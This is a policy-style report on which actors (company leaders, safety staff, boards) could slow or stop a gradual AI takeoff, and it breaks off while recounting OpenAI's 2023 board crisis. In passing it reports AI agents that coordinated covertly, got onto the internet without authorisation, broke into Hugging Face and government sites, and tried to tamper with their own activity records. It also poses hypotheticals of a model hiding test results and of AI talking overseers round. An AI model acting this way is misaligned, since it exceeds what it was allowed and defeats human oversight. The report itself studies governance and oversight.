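# Who controls the decision points during a gradual AI takeoff

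## Where someone could intervene in a gradual takeoff

An AI takeoff is the rise from artificial intelligence (AI) that roughly matches human ability to AI that far exceeds it. A gradual takeoff passes through intermediate stages over months or years, while a fast takeoff happens in one sudden jump. During a gradual takeoff, there should be moments when someone could slow, redirect or stop it, but people who work on AI policy disagree about who could do this. The candidates include frontier companies, which build the most capable models (such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind), as well as company boards, governments, suppliers of chips and cloud computing, courts and insurers.

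### Gradual and fast takeoff

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines. It could build a better machine, which could build a better one again, and Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned of fast takeoff, wrote in 2008 of self-improvement reaching superintelligence in "weeks or less". *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) quotes this passage and disputes it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) sets out the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 scale, in which a slow takeoff lasts decades to centuries, a moderate one months to years and a fast one minutes to days. A gradual takeoff is moderate on this scale, but many later writers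 call it slow, which can mislead.

The main text on the gradualist side is Paul Christiano's *Takeoff speeds* (2018). Christiano, who once led OpenAI's work on making AI do what people intend, measured takeoff by its effect on the economy. He counts takeoff as slow if the economy doubles over some four-year period before it doubles in any single year, a test he repeated in *Arguments about fast takeoff*. Even a slow takeoff would be drastic, because doubling in four years means growing by about 19 per cent a year.

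Christiano argued that a worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so somebody will build the worse version first. A slightly worse version of world-changing AI would change the world nearly as much, so weaker systems should already have changed the world drastically by the time the most powerful ones arrive. He conceded that nuclear weapons are a large exception to the historical pattern. He took the comparison of humans with chimpanzees to be the best argument against him, since a modest biological difference allowed humans, but not chimpanzees, to build cities. He replied that evolution never selected chimpanzees for anything like scientific ability, whereas AI developers push for usefulness at every step.

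Yudkowsky rejected both steps in a debate that Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* later summarised. He argued that one can always find a precursor in hindsight, such as the reactor that almost sustained a chain reaction an hour before the first one did, but that having 95 per cent of the technology need not bring even a tenth of the impact. He expected economic growth to look ordinary until shortly before the end. Christiano himself put the chance of a fast takeoff at about one in three at the time, so the two disagreed less than the debate suggests.

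A gradual takeoff can still be fast. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* compares it to the slope of Mount Everest, which is continuous but steep. In the model it discusses, by the researcher Tom Davidson, AI goes from 20 per cent of human jobs (weighted by economic value) to all of them in about three years, and significantly superhuman systems follow within another year.

The usual models of takeoff speed describe AI capability, A, with the equation dA/dt = kAʳ, so the rate of improvement depends on the level already reached. Growth is exponential if r is 1, and capability becomes infinite at a finite date if r is above 1. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, points out that these models leave out the time each round of the feedback loop takes, since a model has to exist before it can help build its successor. Ord calls this interval the generation time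 and shows that capability can't become infinite at a finite date, however large the improvement per round, unless the generation time shrinks towards zero.

The generation time also affects who can intervene. Training runs can now take three months or more (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*). At three months a round, a two-year takeoff would contain about eight rounds, each with its own choices about what to train and how to use it. If companies learn to improve a model repeatedly without a long new run, people will have only days to make those choices.

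Some forecasters think little time is left before the takeoff begins in earnest. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all expect that, unless someone deliberately slows progress, AI will reach the point during 2027 where a company would rather keep its automated researchers than the best human ones. In Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), Christiano gives a one-in-three chance that superintelligence able to overthrow a government could exist within a year on the current path. He recently joined OpenAI's board but was speaking as a private citizen.

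### Why a gradual takeoff should leave more chances

OpenAI has long favoured a slow takeoff, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, has written that one "gives us more time to figure out empirically how to solve the safety problem". *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*, an essay by two people outside the company, gives the fullest version of the case (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with roughly the full range of human abilities). In a slow takeoff, safety researchers can study powerful systems directly and use one generation of models to help make the next one safe. Governments, which tend to regulate after a problem appears, have time to draft and pass rules, and everyone else has time to adapt. In a sudden jump, capabilities could overshoot the safeguards in place.

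Ord argues that if every release is a large leap, society loses the chance to learn from the harm that moderately capable systems do. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* argues that even if AI systems do most of the safety work, it still matters how long they have at each stage before the next, more capable generation arrives. Daniel Kokotajlo and Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote a 2026 plan for slowing the race to superintelligence, told Axios in *First look* (2026) that they want development to take perhaps a decade instead of a single year.

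There are good objections to this. One reader of the essay on OpenAI's strategy replied that nobody can choose a slow takeoff, since the speed depends mostly on the technology, and the point was largely conceded on the essay's behalf. The essay also acknowledges that a slower takeoff lets more companies and countries catch up, which makes agreement harder. Yudkowsky doubted that visible warnings lead to a proportionate response, citing the lack of urgency in expanding Covid-19 vaccine production.

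These objections narrow the central claim but don't refute it. A gradual takeoff provides intervals for intervention, but an interval is useful only if someone is in a position to act during it.

### Seven decision points

Chan and colleagues describe an intelligence explosion as an extremely rapid series of decisions to train and deploy AI systems. This section breaks that series into seven decision points, where a person or organization could change what happens next. They occur in roughly the order below for each model and then repeat for its successor, though an incident can occur at any stage.

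1. Starting a large training run. Training is the process that produces a model: software adjusts billions of internal numbers, the model's weights, until it performs well on the data and tasks its developers set. This uses up compute, meaning chips and the time they spend running. The preparation is slow and conspicuous. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* put the largest AI supercomputer known at the time at about 300 megawatts, and described data centres of more than a gigawatt as projects of several years, with four to five for Meta's Hyperion site. The start of the run is much less conspicuous, because by then the company is only assigning machines it already owns or rents. Up to that moment someone can delay the run, shrink it or attach conditions. Afterwards there are months of spending to protect.

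2. First internal use of the new model. Internal deployment means using a model for real work inside the company that built it. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, expect the most advanced systems to go to work there first, and some of them never to leave. In practice staff connect the model to the company's code, data and computing cluster. The choices are who may use it, what it may touch, and which tests have to come before any of that. Outsiders need not notice anything.

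3. Letting models do AI research with little human review. An engineer who reads every line that a model writes has an assistant. An engineer who sets a goal in the morning and looks at the results in the evening has given up most of the choices in between. Companies slide from one arrangement to the other, and Anthropic's own measure of research work done under only high-level supervision rose from 1 to 26 per cent in five months of 2026, so there may be no date on which anyone decided. A rule could create one. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that companies use for AI research only models that finished training at least nine months earlier.

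4. Release to outsiders. Here the company sells access to the model or publishes it. It can also hold the model back, limit it to chosen customers or add filters against misuse. This is the most public of the seven moments, and much proposed regulation attaches to it. Its weakness as a brake is that a model withheld from customers can go on working inside the company, including on its own successor.

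5. Responding to an incident. In 2026 OpenAI gave roughly 1,200 internal AI agents a set of hacking tests to complete in isolation from one another. According to Chan and colleagues, the agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and tried to tamper with the records of what they had done. After something like this, somebody has to choose between switching off the agents involved, withdrawing the underlying model from all its other work, and fixing the fault and carrying on. The AI Futures Project recommends settling in advance which person may withdraw an internal model.

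6. Slowing or pausing at a capability threshold. Frontier companies publish safety frameworks, policies that say which capabilities call for which safeguards and who decides. A law or treaty could set thresholds too. Deliberately limiting the speed of the frontier goes by the name of pacing, and it need not mean a full stop. One option from the AI Futures Project would oblige companies to spend, for example, at least 70 per cent of their compute on serving customers and 25 per cent on safety research whose results they publish, leaving about 5 per cent for making models more capable. Christiano adds a reason to act early. He wants companies to pause work on better algorithms until they can protect their weights and research secrets, because once a rival state has stolen them, a company that sees its models going wrong may no longer be able to slow down. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board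 member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, quotes him on that work: "I think they should stop that right now."

7. Handoff. This is the point at which AI systems, and no longer people, manage the further development of AI. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* spells out what the systems would take over: nearly all the work of building their successors, the handling of outside risks, and strategy. Kokotajlo's *Types of Handoff to AIs* (2026) separates handing off trust from handing off decisions. People hand off trust when they put AI systems in a position to do them grave harm and rely on the systems not to. They hand off decisions when they do whatever the AI recommends, even if a human still signs the paper. A programmer who accepts every suggestion from a coding model has done this on a small scale. A national oversight committee that has stopped objecting,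 because each objection ended with the AI talking it round, has done it on a large one. A commenter on Kokotajlo's draft doubted that anyone would ever make a choice that felt like handing off trust. If that is right, the last decision point is also the easiest to pass without noticing.

### What control requires

An actor present at a decision point needs five things to control it: information, authority, means, time and willingness. It must know that the moment has come and what is at stake. It must have a recognised right to decide, under law, contract or company rules. It also needs a practical way to make the decision take effect, such as the ability to cut off a model's access to computers, and enough time to act before the outcome is settled. Willingness matters because stopping costs money and may give a competitor the lead.

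An intervention requires information, authority, the means to act, willingness and time, and it can fail if only one of these is missing. Suppose that a company's directors learn on a Monday that a new internal model has begun to design its own successor and has hidden some of its test results. The company's rules let them order a halt, engineers are ready to carry it out, and every director wants to give the order. But the same rules require seven days' notice for a meeting, and by Thursday the successor is finished and running the next round of research. The directors can still vote the following week, but by then it is too late to prevent the successor from being built.

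Authority is often missing in real proposals. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a framework under which a US government body, CAISI, would have to evaluate models before release. CAISI could not block a release, and if it missed its deadline the developer could go ahead anyway. It would gain information about the models, but only if it had enough staff to keep up. The Institute for Progress recounts that in July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier companies called for the US government to build the capacity to pace automated AI research. Many of them work close to the machines, yet they asked the government to act, which suggests that they did not think they could slow the research themselves.

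The knowledge and power needed to intervene can be split between actors. For example, an outside evaluator may have information that a regulator needs but lack the regulator's power to act on it. Together they control a decision point only if the information reaches the regulator before the model moves to its next stage.

### Who might have control

Company leaders set budgets, approve training runs and decide who may use a model. Safety staff test the models and advise those leaders. Boards can overrule or dismiss the chief executive. Governments can pass laws, issue orders and, as a last resort, use force. Cloud and chip suppliers provide the hardware needed to train or run a frontier model. Courts can forbid conduct or make companies pay for harm, and insurers can charge more to cover a risk or refuse to cover it.

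The case for company leaders is that they know first and can act the same day. Those who look to boards or governments reply that these bodies have ultimate authority over the chief executive, and that a leader in a race is the person least willing to stop. The case for suppliers is that a company needs their machines, whatever its leaders want. Courts and insurers usually act late, so the case for them is that companies make different choices when they know they could lose a lawsuit or be refused insurance.

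Two further disputes affect all of these positions. One is how much companies' internal use of AI, especially to automate AI research, hides the important moments from outsiders. The other is whether the seven decision points are separate or an early choice settles several of the later ones.

A grid of the five groups (company leaders with their safety staff, boards, governments, suppliers, and courts with insurers) and the seven decision points has 35 cells. A group controls a decision point only if it meets all five conditions there. Where it doesn't, it is useful to record which condition it lacks, because the remedies differ. For example, a legislature can grant authority and compel disclosure, but it is much harder for it to make a group willing to act or give it an extra month.

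## The case that company leaders decide

Company leaders come closer than anyone else to meeting all five conditions for control. They see a new model's test results first, sometimes months before outsiders learn that the model exists. They also decide how to use the computing cluster and who works on what. A chief executive needs almost nobody's permission to postpone a training run, keep a model inside the company or shut down a misbehaving agent, or to press ahead in any of these cases.

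Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has asked for a law that would require companies to carry out a risk assessment each time they start developing a model or start using one internally. He also wants the government to block models whose safeguards lag behind their capabilities (Deutscher, 2026, *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic's internal safety efforts*). US law probably does not already do this, since he would then have little reason to ask.

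OpenAI's conduct in the late summer of 2026 shows how quickly company leaders can act. On 20 August, *OpenAI Halts AI Training on Advanced Model* (Dupré, 2026) reported that the company was slowing the development and release of new models because of concerns about security and alignment (the work of making AI do what people intend). In the week of 21 September, it paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that some of its AI agents had exceeded their instructions and got into government websites without authorisation. On 28 September, it held back a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of its own researchers' concerns. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). It had become more persistent at finishing tasks, which OpenAI had to weigh against unauthorised behaviour.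 In under six weeks, the company's leaders had intervened at three of the seven decision points: a training run, a release and the response to an incident.

OpenAI acted under some pressure. The announcement about GPT-6.1 Astra came a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump in Washington. It is hard to know how much of this OpenAI would have done without outside scrutiny, but it did not need anyone else's approval.

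This kind of power covers only the leaders' own company. OpenAI's leaders could pause OpenAI, but they had no say over training runs at Anthropic or Google, and a takeoff can continue as long as one company keeps developing AI.

### Who signs off

A safety framework in principle limits leaders' freedom by stating publicly, in advance, what evidence the company needs before it goes further, but the same leaders usually judge that evidence.

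Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, gives the final word to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a designated staff member who runs and interprets the policy and approves development and deployment decisions. Specialists inside the company draft a risk report and colleagues criticise it. The chief executive and the officer then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for the company's plans, and afterwards inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body of trustees. There is no tiebreaker if the two disagree.

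Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, rather than for each training run or release. If it concludes that a model already in use inside the company poses significantly greater risks, from misalignment or from automated research, than any it has analysed in public, it has 30 days to publish an analysis. By then the model may have done a month of research. In the next full report, Anthropic must discuss whether its decisions to use such models still seem reasonable. That can help it learn, but it comes too late to stop anything. The law Amodei wants would require the assessment at the start of training and of internal use, when it could still change the outcome.

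The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a similar structure with different titles. A Safety Advisory Group of staff reviews the evidence about a model's capabilities and safeguards, then makes recommendations. The chief executive or a designee decides whether to deploy the model and which remaining risks to accept. The board can reverse the decision.

Google DeepMind relies more on committees. Under its February 2025 Frontier Safety Framework, internal councils approve the plan for handling a model that approaches a critical level of capability. The company had previously concentrated on public launches, but in September 2025 it added a review before large internal deployments of models with advanced research abilities.

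None of the three companies gives its safety team a veto over the people at the top. Anthropic comes closest, because the Responsible Scaling Officer's approval counts alongside the chief executive's. But the officer is one person, whose independence depends a good deal on who holds the post.

### What happens if a rival presses on

According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic dropped that unconditional commitment when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. It argued that the overall danger depends on every developer. If careful developers stopped and careless ones didn't, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their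 ability to do safety research on the best models.

Anthropic must still delay in two situations. In the first, it has built or is about to build a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It must then delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it no longer believes its lead is significant. In the second, every competitor with such a model has strong safeguards, and Anthropic must wait until its own are at least as good. In the case that worries people most, where a careless rival is close behind, Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing.

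A lot also depends on what counts as highly capable. A model qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. It also qualifies if the company sees or expects AI progress at twice the normal rate, plausibly because of automated research. That means two years' progress in one, so if a normal year's progress is equivalent to a ninefold increase in computing power, a year at the doubled rate is equivalent to an 81-fold increase.

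The second test may be close to being met. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, studied Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff in 2026. As ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports, METR estimated that the company was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and attributed much of the gain to help from AI. This doesn't settle whether the test has been met, because the test covers capabilities in general and compares progress with the fastest Anthropic has seen over at least three generations of models without significant help from AI. In July the company also decided that a steady or slowing pace doesn't count, even if progress would be far slower without AI tools. These definitions may be sensible, and Anthropic admits that it has found the threshold hard to define. But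 the people who decide whether the test has been met would themselves be bound by a finding that it has.

The other two companies have left themselves similar discretion. OpenAI's 2025 framework lets it adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed and publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and its protections would have to stay stricter than the rival's. Google DeepMind wrote in its February 2025 framework that its adoption of the protocols may depend on whether others adopt similar ones.

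Anthropic's argument for such clauses is that a company that stops alone may make things worse if a more reckless one takes its place. This is reasonable, but all three companies have reasoned the same way, so each can relax its commitments by pointing to the others. This can happen even if none of them behaves recklessly, because each only has to be unsure what the others are doing, as companies that keep their best models secret normally are.

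### What Anthropic decided in November 2026

The best evidence that a company's leaders might slow down anyway came on 30 November 2026, when Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which set out principles for legislation and listed what Anthropic was already doing without it. He had called for a slower pace that September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which described how he had come to think that safety work needed time to catch up with capabilities. One of the two things that convinced him was the speed of progress since the summer.

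Anthropic postponed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model "by at least six weeks, from November to January", according to a passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). It had decided to require a higher standard of alignment and security than it had at the time. The main aims were to protect the model's weights better and to improve its alignment. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision and, according to ABC News, that Anthropic would extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied with its progress by January.

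Anthropic also adopted a rule that for 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research meant to make future models more capable. During that time, it can still use the model for other work and use older models for capabilities research. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, notes that Amodei called the delay experimental and a small first step.

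The third decision was about releasing models to customers. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. The pause still allows limited release and internal use.

Anthropic also plans to move more than 100 additional engineers to safety work. Deutscher adds that the company is replacing other firms' software with its own code, which should make the weights harder to steal. Hours after Amodei's essay appeared, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, wrote that their company had taken a step similar to the pretraining delay with its next flagship model.

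All of these decisions are voluntary, and they differ in how easily Anthropic could go back on them and in whether anyone would notice.

| Decision | How Anthropic could undo it | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining delay | Start the run when its leaders are satisfied | Almost nothing directly, though staff or evaluators inside could contradict the company |
| 14-day wait | End the experiment, or judge that a new model doesn't advance the frontier | Nothing, without records of which model did which research |
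| Pause in general releases | Put a new model on sale | A new model on general sale, which customers would notice at once |
| More engineers on safety | Move them back, or widen what counts as safety work | Job titles and published research, but not how people spend their days |

The delay is the hardest of these to interpret. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether it might be "safety-washing". The commenter suggested that Anthropic might have just finished pretraining one set of models and be about to spend the next weeks on later stages of training anyway, so the pause would fall in a natural gap. Another replied that Amodei had been so public about the delay that someone would blow the whistle if it were a sham. Both points seem fair. Anthropic has begun to work with embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with nearly the same access as an employee. They are better placed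 than the commenters to find out how Anthropic is using its cluster.

Amodei called six weeks very substantial in a race where US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The effect on capabilities is probably much smaller than six weeks, because other research continues. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates a median effect of two to three days.

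The financial cost to Anthropic is harder to see. The company had gone public only 11 days earlier, and its shares rose by 15.9 per cent on the day of the announcement. Investors didn't punish the company that day, though the expectation that they would is a common explanation for why executives can't slow down. This is weak evidence, because it covers only one day and share prices move for many reasons.

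### How far leaders will go alone

Critics said the November decisions did not go far enough. The mathematician Olle Häggström had earlier compared frontier AI development to driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he calculated how much delay the waiting period would add. If six more generations of models separate the start of runaway self-improvement from the point where Anthropic can no longer stop it, six 14-day waits would add 84 days, on the generous assumption that nothing else advances in the meantime. He also pointed out that Amodei wants the law to impose a wait of 60 to 90 days but won't adopt one that long unless his competitors do too.

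Amodei describes a "race to the top", in which one company shows that careful practices are possible and others copy them to attract staff and customers. The strategy works better for a company that is ahead, and he concedes that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, sees that effect as most of the problem. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), he argues that Anthropic's example leads others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety, and that the level of safety on offer is still far too low. Amodei says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. This is a real commitment of a sort, but it takes effect only if the company's own beliefs change.

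In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026), the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving describes one option between a six-week delay and giving up. A company announces that it has stopped its frontier training runs, and possibly its smaller-scale capabilities research too. It defines the pause in terms of its own teams and projects, which is much easier than negotiating a definition that fits everyone. Its researchers move to alignment or products, so nobody loses a job. The company invites others to follow and resumes if they don't.

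The usual alternative is a promise to pause only if competitors do. Irving doubts that this is easier to get, though many people assume it is because it requires nothing of a company until others agree. A company that made such a promise would have to act on ambiguous evidence about its rivals' behaviour and intentions, and companies tend not to act on such evidence. Stopping first and watching what happens requires less guesswork. Anthropic's delay has some features of Irving's plan, including the reassigned engineers, but Amodei didn't tie its length to what other companies do. Altman and Brockman described a similar step at OpenAI within hours of Amodei's essay, so OpenAI may well have made the decision beforehand rather than in response.

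Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research offers a way to think about how much the most willing executive could achieve. In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025), he sorts possible futures by how much political will there is to deal with misalignment, the danger that AI systems pursue goals nobody intended.

Plan A needs strong international cooperation and allows about ten years of heavy investment in safety during a slow, controlled takeoff. Under Plan B the US government secures one to three years. Plan C needs only a leading company willing to use its own lead of two to nine months for safety before a quick and possibly "janky" handoff to AI systems. In Plan D the company as a whole has little interest in safety, and a small team does what it can with limited compute. Plan E has even less support. Greenblatt puts the chance of an AI takeover at 7 per cent under Plan A and 75 per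 cent under Plan E. These figures are personal judgements, not derived from a model or data set, but few people in the field would dispute their order.

Company leaders can carry out Plan C by themselves, but Plans A and B need governments. Even Plan C assumes that the careful company is ahead. If its lead is two to nine months, a complete six-week stop would use up about 15 to 70 per cent of it. Anthropic's delay, which left other research running, used much less.

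Altman and Brockman seem to accept that the rest has to come from common rules. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, but insist that it is imperative to keep building smarter AI. Both companies' leaders are therefore asking for a constraint that would bind everyone. Whether one reads this as sincere or convenient, they are telling the public not to expect them to stop alone.

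### What staff can change

If leaders won't go far enough by themselves, their employees might push them. Safety staff often have the information before the chief executive does, but they have very little authority.

In *Ten people on the inside* (2025), Buck Shlegeris, who leads Redwood Research, imagines a company in a hurry whose leaders don't take misalignment seriously, though about ten employees do. These employees have a modest amount of compute and enough influence to introduce precautions that need few resources and don't get in the way of the company's plans, but they can't order a delay. Shlegeris thinks they could still do something useful. The situation is much the same as in Greenblatt's Plan D.

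Commenters objected that even these assumptions are too optimistic. A company that careless might not employ ten such people, might not give them compute, or might ignore their advice once it became inconvenient. The objection is strong because the ten depend on leaders for their jobs, compute and influence, and leaders could take these away. But it fits some companies much better than others. Anthropic is moving over 100 engineers to safety at once, and OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because of what its researchers had found. OpenAI's leaders still made that decision, but they based it on evidence from staff, which is about as much influence as an adviser can hope for.

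Anthropic has also given its employees formal ways to get information and raise concerns, though none of these lets an employee halt a training run. At least 200 employees receive each risk report without redactions, and other staff with regular clearance get a version with few redactions. Until July, all staff with regular clearance received the full text, but Anthropic restricted access because some of the material was highly sensitive and the company was growing. Staff can report suspected breaches of the policy anonymously, and to someone other than the Responsible Scaling Officer. The board hears about reports of breaches every quarter. The company also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop people from raising safety concerns in public.

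Employees might make up for their lack of rank by acting in large numbers. *Pacing the Frontier*, a July letter from more than 1,300 employees, appealed to the US government. By the end of September, OpenAI had paused training, Amodei had called for a slower pace, and Altman and other executives had made similar appeals. OpenAI also had serious incidents to deal with in those months, and Amodei pointed to the speed of AI progress, so it is unclear how much the letter contributed. Its main effect may have been to make it safe for executives to call for a slowdown, since so many of the people who would have to carry it out had already asked for one.

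Staff also have influence before they join. Amodei writes that when candidates accept a job because Anthropic follows some responsible practice, he asks them to say so to the companies they turned down. Once a few have done this, he says, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He is an interested party, but the mechanism is believable because few people can do this work and every frontier company wants them. It could also work against Anthropic. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes an acrimonious split between the company and the safety movement that helped create it. If people from that movement start to choose other jobs, they can tell Anthropic or its rivals why they did so.

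### Leaving or staying

Some employees have concluded that they can do more from outside. The researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. According to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, Coxon warned that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Deutscher (2026) reported on the argument that followed in *Anthropic researcher’s resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion*, and public attention to the subject rose sharply. Digital Market Reports recounted that David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had left the company by early October and called its culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when it needs to. On 8 October the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio urged others to leave too in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier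 AI companies*.

The strategy is known as SURA, for "stop unilaterally, raise awareness". As Vitalik Buterin (2026) explains it in *Contra Scott on SURA*, an employee who believes that their company is recklessly building something that could end the world should stop working there at once and then tell the media and governments why. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, considers this the obvious thing to do. He thinks that anyone who keeps helping to build such a thing needs an extremely good reason, and that people who quit while raising the alarm clearly have an effect.

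Coxon's case partly supports him. One researcher's resignation got attention that a well-argued internal memo never gets, and Amodei's first essay on pacing came out within days. But Amodei wrote that he had been changing his mind over several months, so the resignation can't have been the main cause. Nobody has shown that it changed a decision about any particular model.

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, made the best-known case against SURA. *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes a reply in which he says his first choice is a mutual pause that includes governments, and his second is a pause that the most safety-minded companies arrange among themselves. In case both fail, he wants to keep open what he calls plan C, which resembles Greenblatt's. The careful companies would get as far ahead as they can, use the lead to make their most powerful systems safe,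 and release them only when a less careful competitor is about to catch up. Under that plan, resignations from the careful companies would do harm, because they would slow those companies instead of their less careful competitors and remove the people who would have insisted on using the lead for safety.

Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, replies that people who openly want their own side to dominate have essentially the same plan. In his account, both groups argue that powerful AI is dangerous, that they are the good ones, and that they should therefore build it first. He says he has only medium confidence in this view, but he has found a weakness in plan C, which relies on leaders keeping a promise at the moment when they would gain most from breaking it. Employees who stay for the sake of plan C are betting that they could hold their leaders to that promise.

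Not everyone who stays, or joins, is making that bet. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith left the funder Open Philanthropy for Anthropic in late 2025, after years of studying risks from advanced AI. He writes in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025) that his new job is to help design the character of Claude, Anthropic's model. Someone in that position can affect how a very widely used AI system behaves without having any say over when the company trains the next one. The case for staying is fairly strong for a person with such skills. It is weaker for an engineer who mainly makes models more capable, because that engineer contributes directly to the danger and has little influence over policy.

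Automation is changing the value of both choices. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August, interactive AI agents were working six hours for every hour employees worked. Junior technical posts made up a smaller share of the company's hiring, and managers looked more for autonomy and judgement than for technical expertise. So the company loses less than before when a junior engineer resigns in protest. Senior people may have gained leverage for the time being, because human attention has become the bottleneck. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce.

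The threat of leaving gives employees leverage only until models can replace every research scientist and engineer at Anthropic at a competitive cost, which is the first of the company's own tests for a highly capable model. From then on, the company could continue its research despite a mass walkout.

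## The case that boards can overrule executives

A company's board of directors can dismiss its chief executive. At most companies shareholders elect the directors and expect them to look after the share price, so a board is unlikely to stop a profitable model that might endanger the public. OpenAI and Anthropic say their boards are different because a body with a public mission chooses all or most of the directors. At OpenAI this body is a charity, the OpenAI Foundation, and at Anthropic it is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees own no shares in the company. Anthropic (2026) described the trust as a check on how it develops and deploys AI when it announced in July 2026 that the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke was joining as a trustee.

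On this view, a reckless chief executive would face directors who don't depend on investors for their seats. The directors could forbid the release of a model, or appoint a new chief executive who would forbid it. They wouldn't need to wait for a new law, because they already have authority over everything the company does.

### What a board can do

OpenAI and Anthropic are both Delaware corporations, and Delaware law puts the board in charge of a company's business. Directors appoint the chief executive and can remove them at any time without proving misconduct. A merger or a change to the company's charter requires the board's approval. Each director may inspect the company's records for purposes related to the job, but directors can give orders only by voting as a board. Paul Christiano, for example, would need the support of a majority of OpenAI's directors before the company had to act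 on his call for a pause.

Both companies are also public benefit corporations, whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company's conduct materially affects, and a public purpose written into the charter. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its filing to go public, gives that purpose as the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), the law professor Stavros Gadinis contrasts this structure with Twitter's when Elon Musk bought it. He says Musk's offer was so high that Twitter's directors would have breached their duties by refusing it, even if they had thought him the wrong owner. Directors of a public benefit corporation could have considered other interests.

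This status protects directors who give up profit for safety, but does little to make them do so. The law sets no weights for the three interests, and only shareholders with large enough holdings can sue over how directors balance them.

Few of the seven decision points normally reach a board. Directors approve very large spending, so they usually vote on the data centres and chip contracts needed for a training run, perhaps years beforehand, but they don't normally vote on the run itself. Managers decide when staff start using a new model and how closely anyone reviews its work, and directors tend to hear about an incident after the first response. At OpenAI, a board committee can block a release. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide on releases and inform the board afterwards. A decision to hand off work to AI systems would reach a board only if someone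 recognised it as a handoff.

Boards have the most influence over thresholds for slowing or pausing, because they can approve or reject the policy that sets them. Before February 2026, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy required the board to approve any changes to it, in consultation with the trust, so the directors presumably agreed when the company dropped its unconditional promise to pause.

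### Five days at OpenAI

OpenAI's board is the only one at a frontier company to have dismissed its chief executive in a dispute over the company's mission, and it reversed the decision within five days. At the time, in November 2023, OpenAI was a nonprofit that controlled a business, and its six directors owed their duty to the mission rather than to investors. The directors were Sam Altman, the chief executive; Greg Brockman, the president; Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist; and Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner, who came from outside the company.

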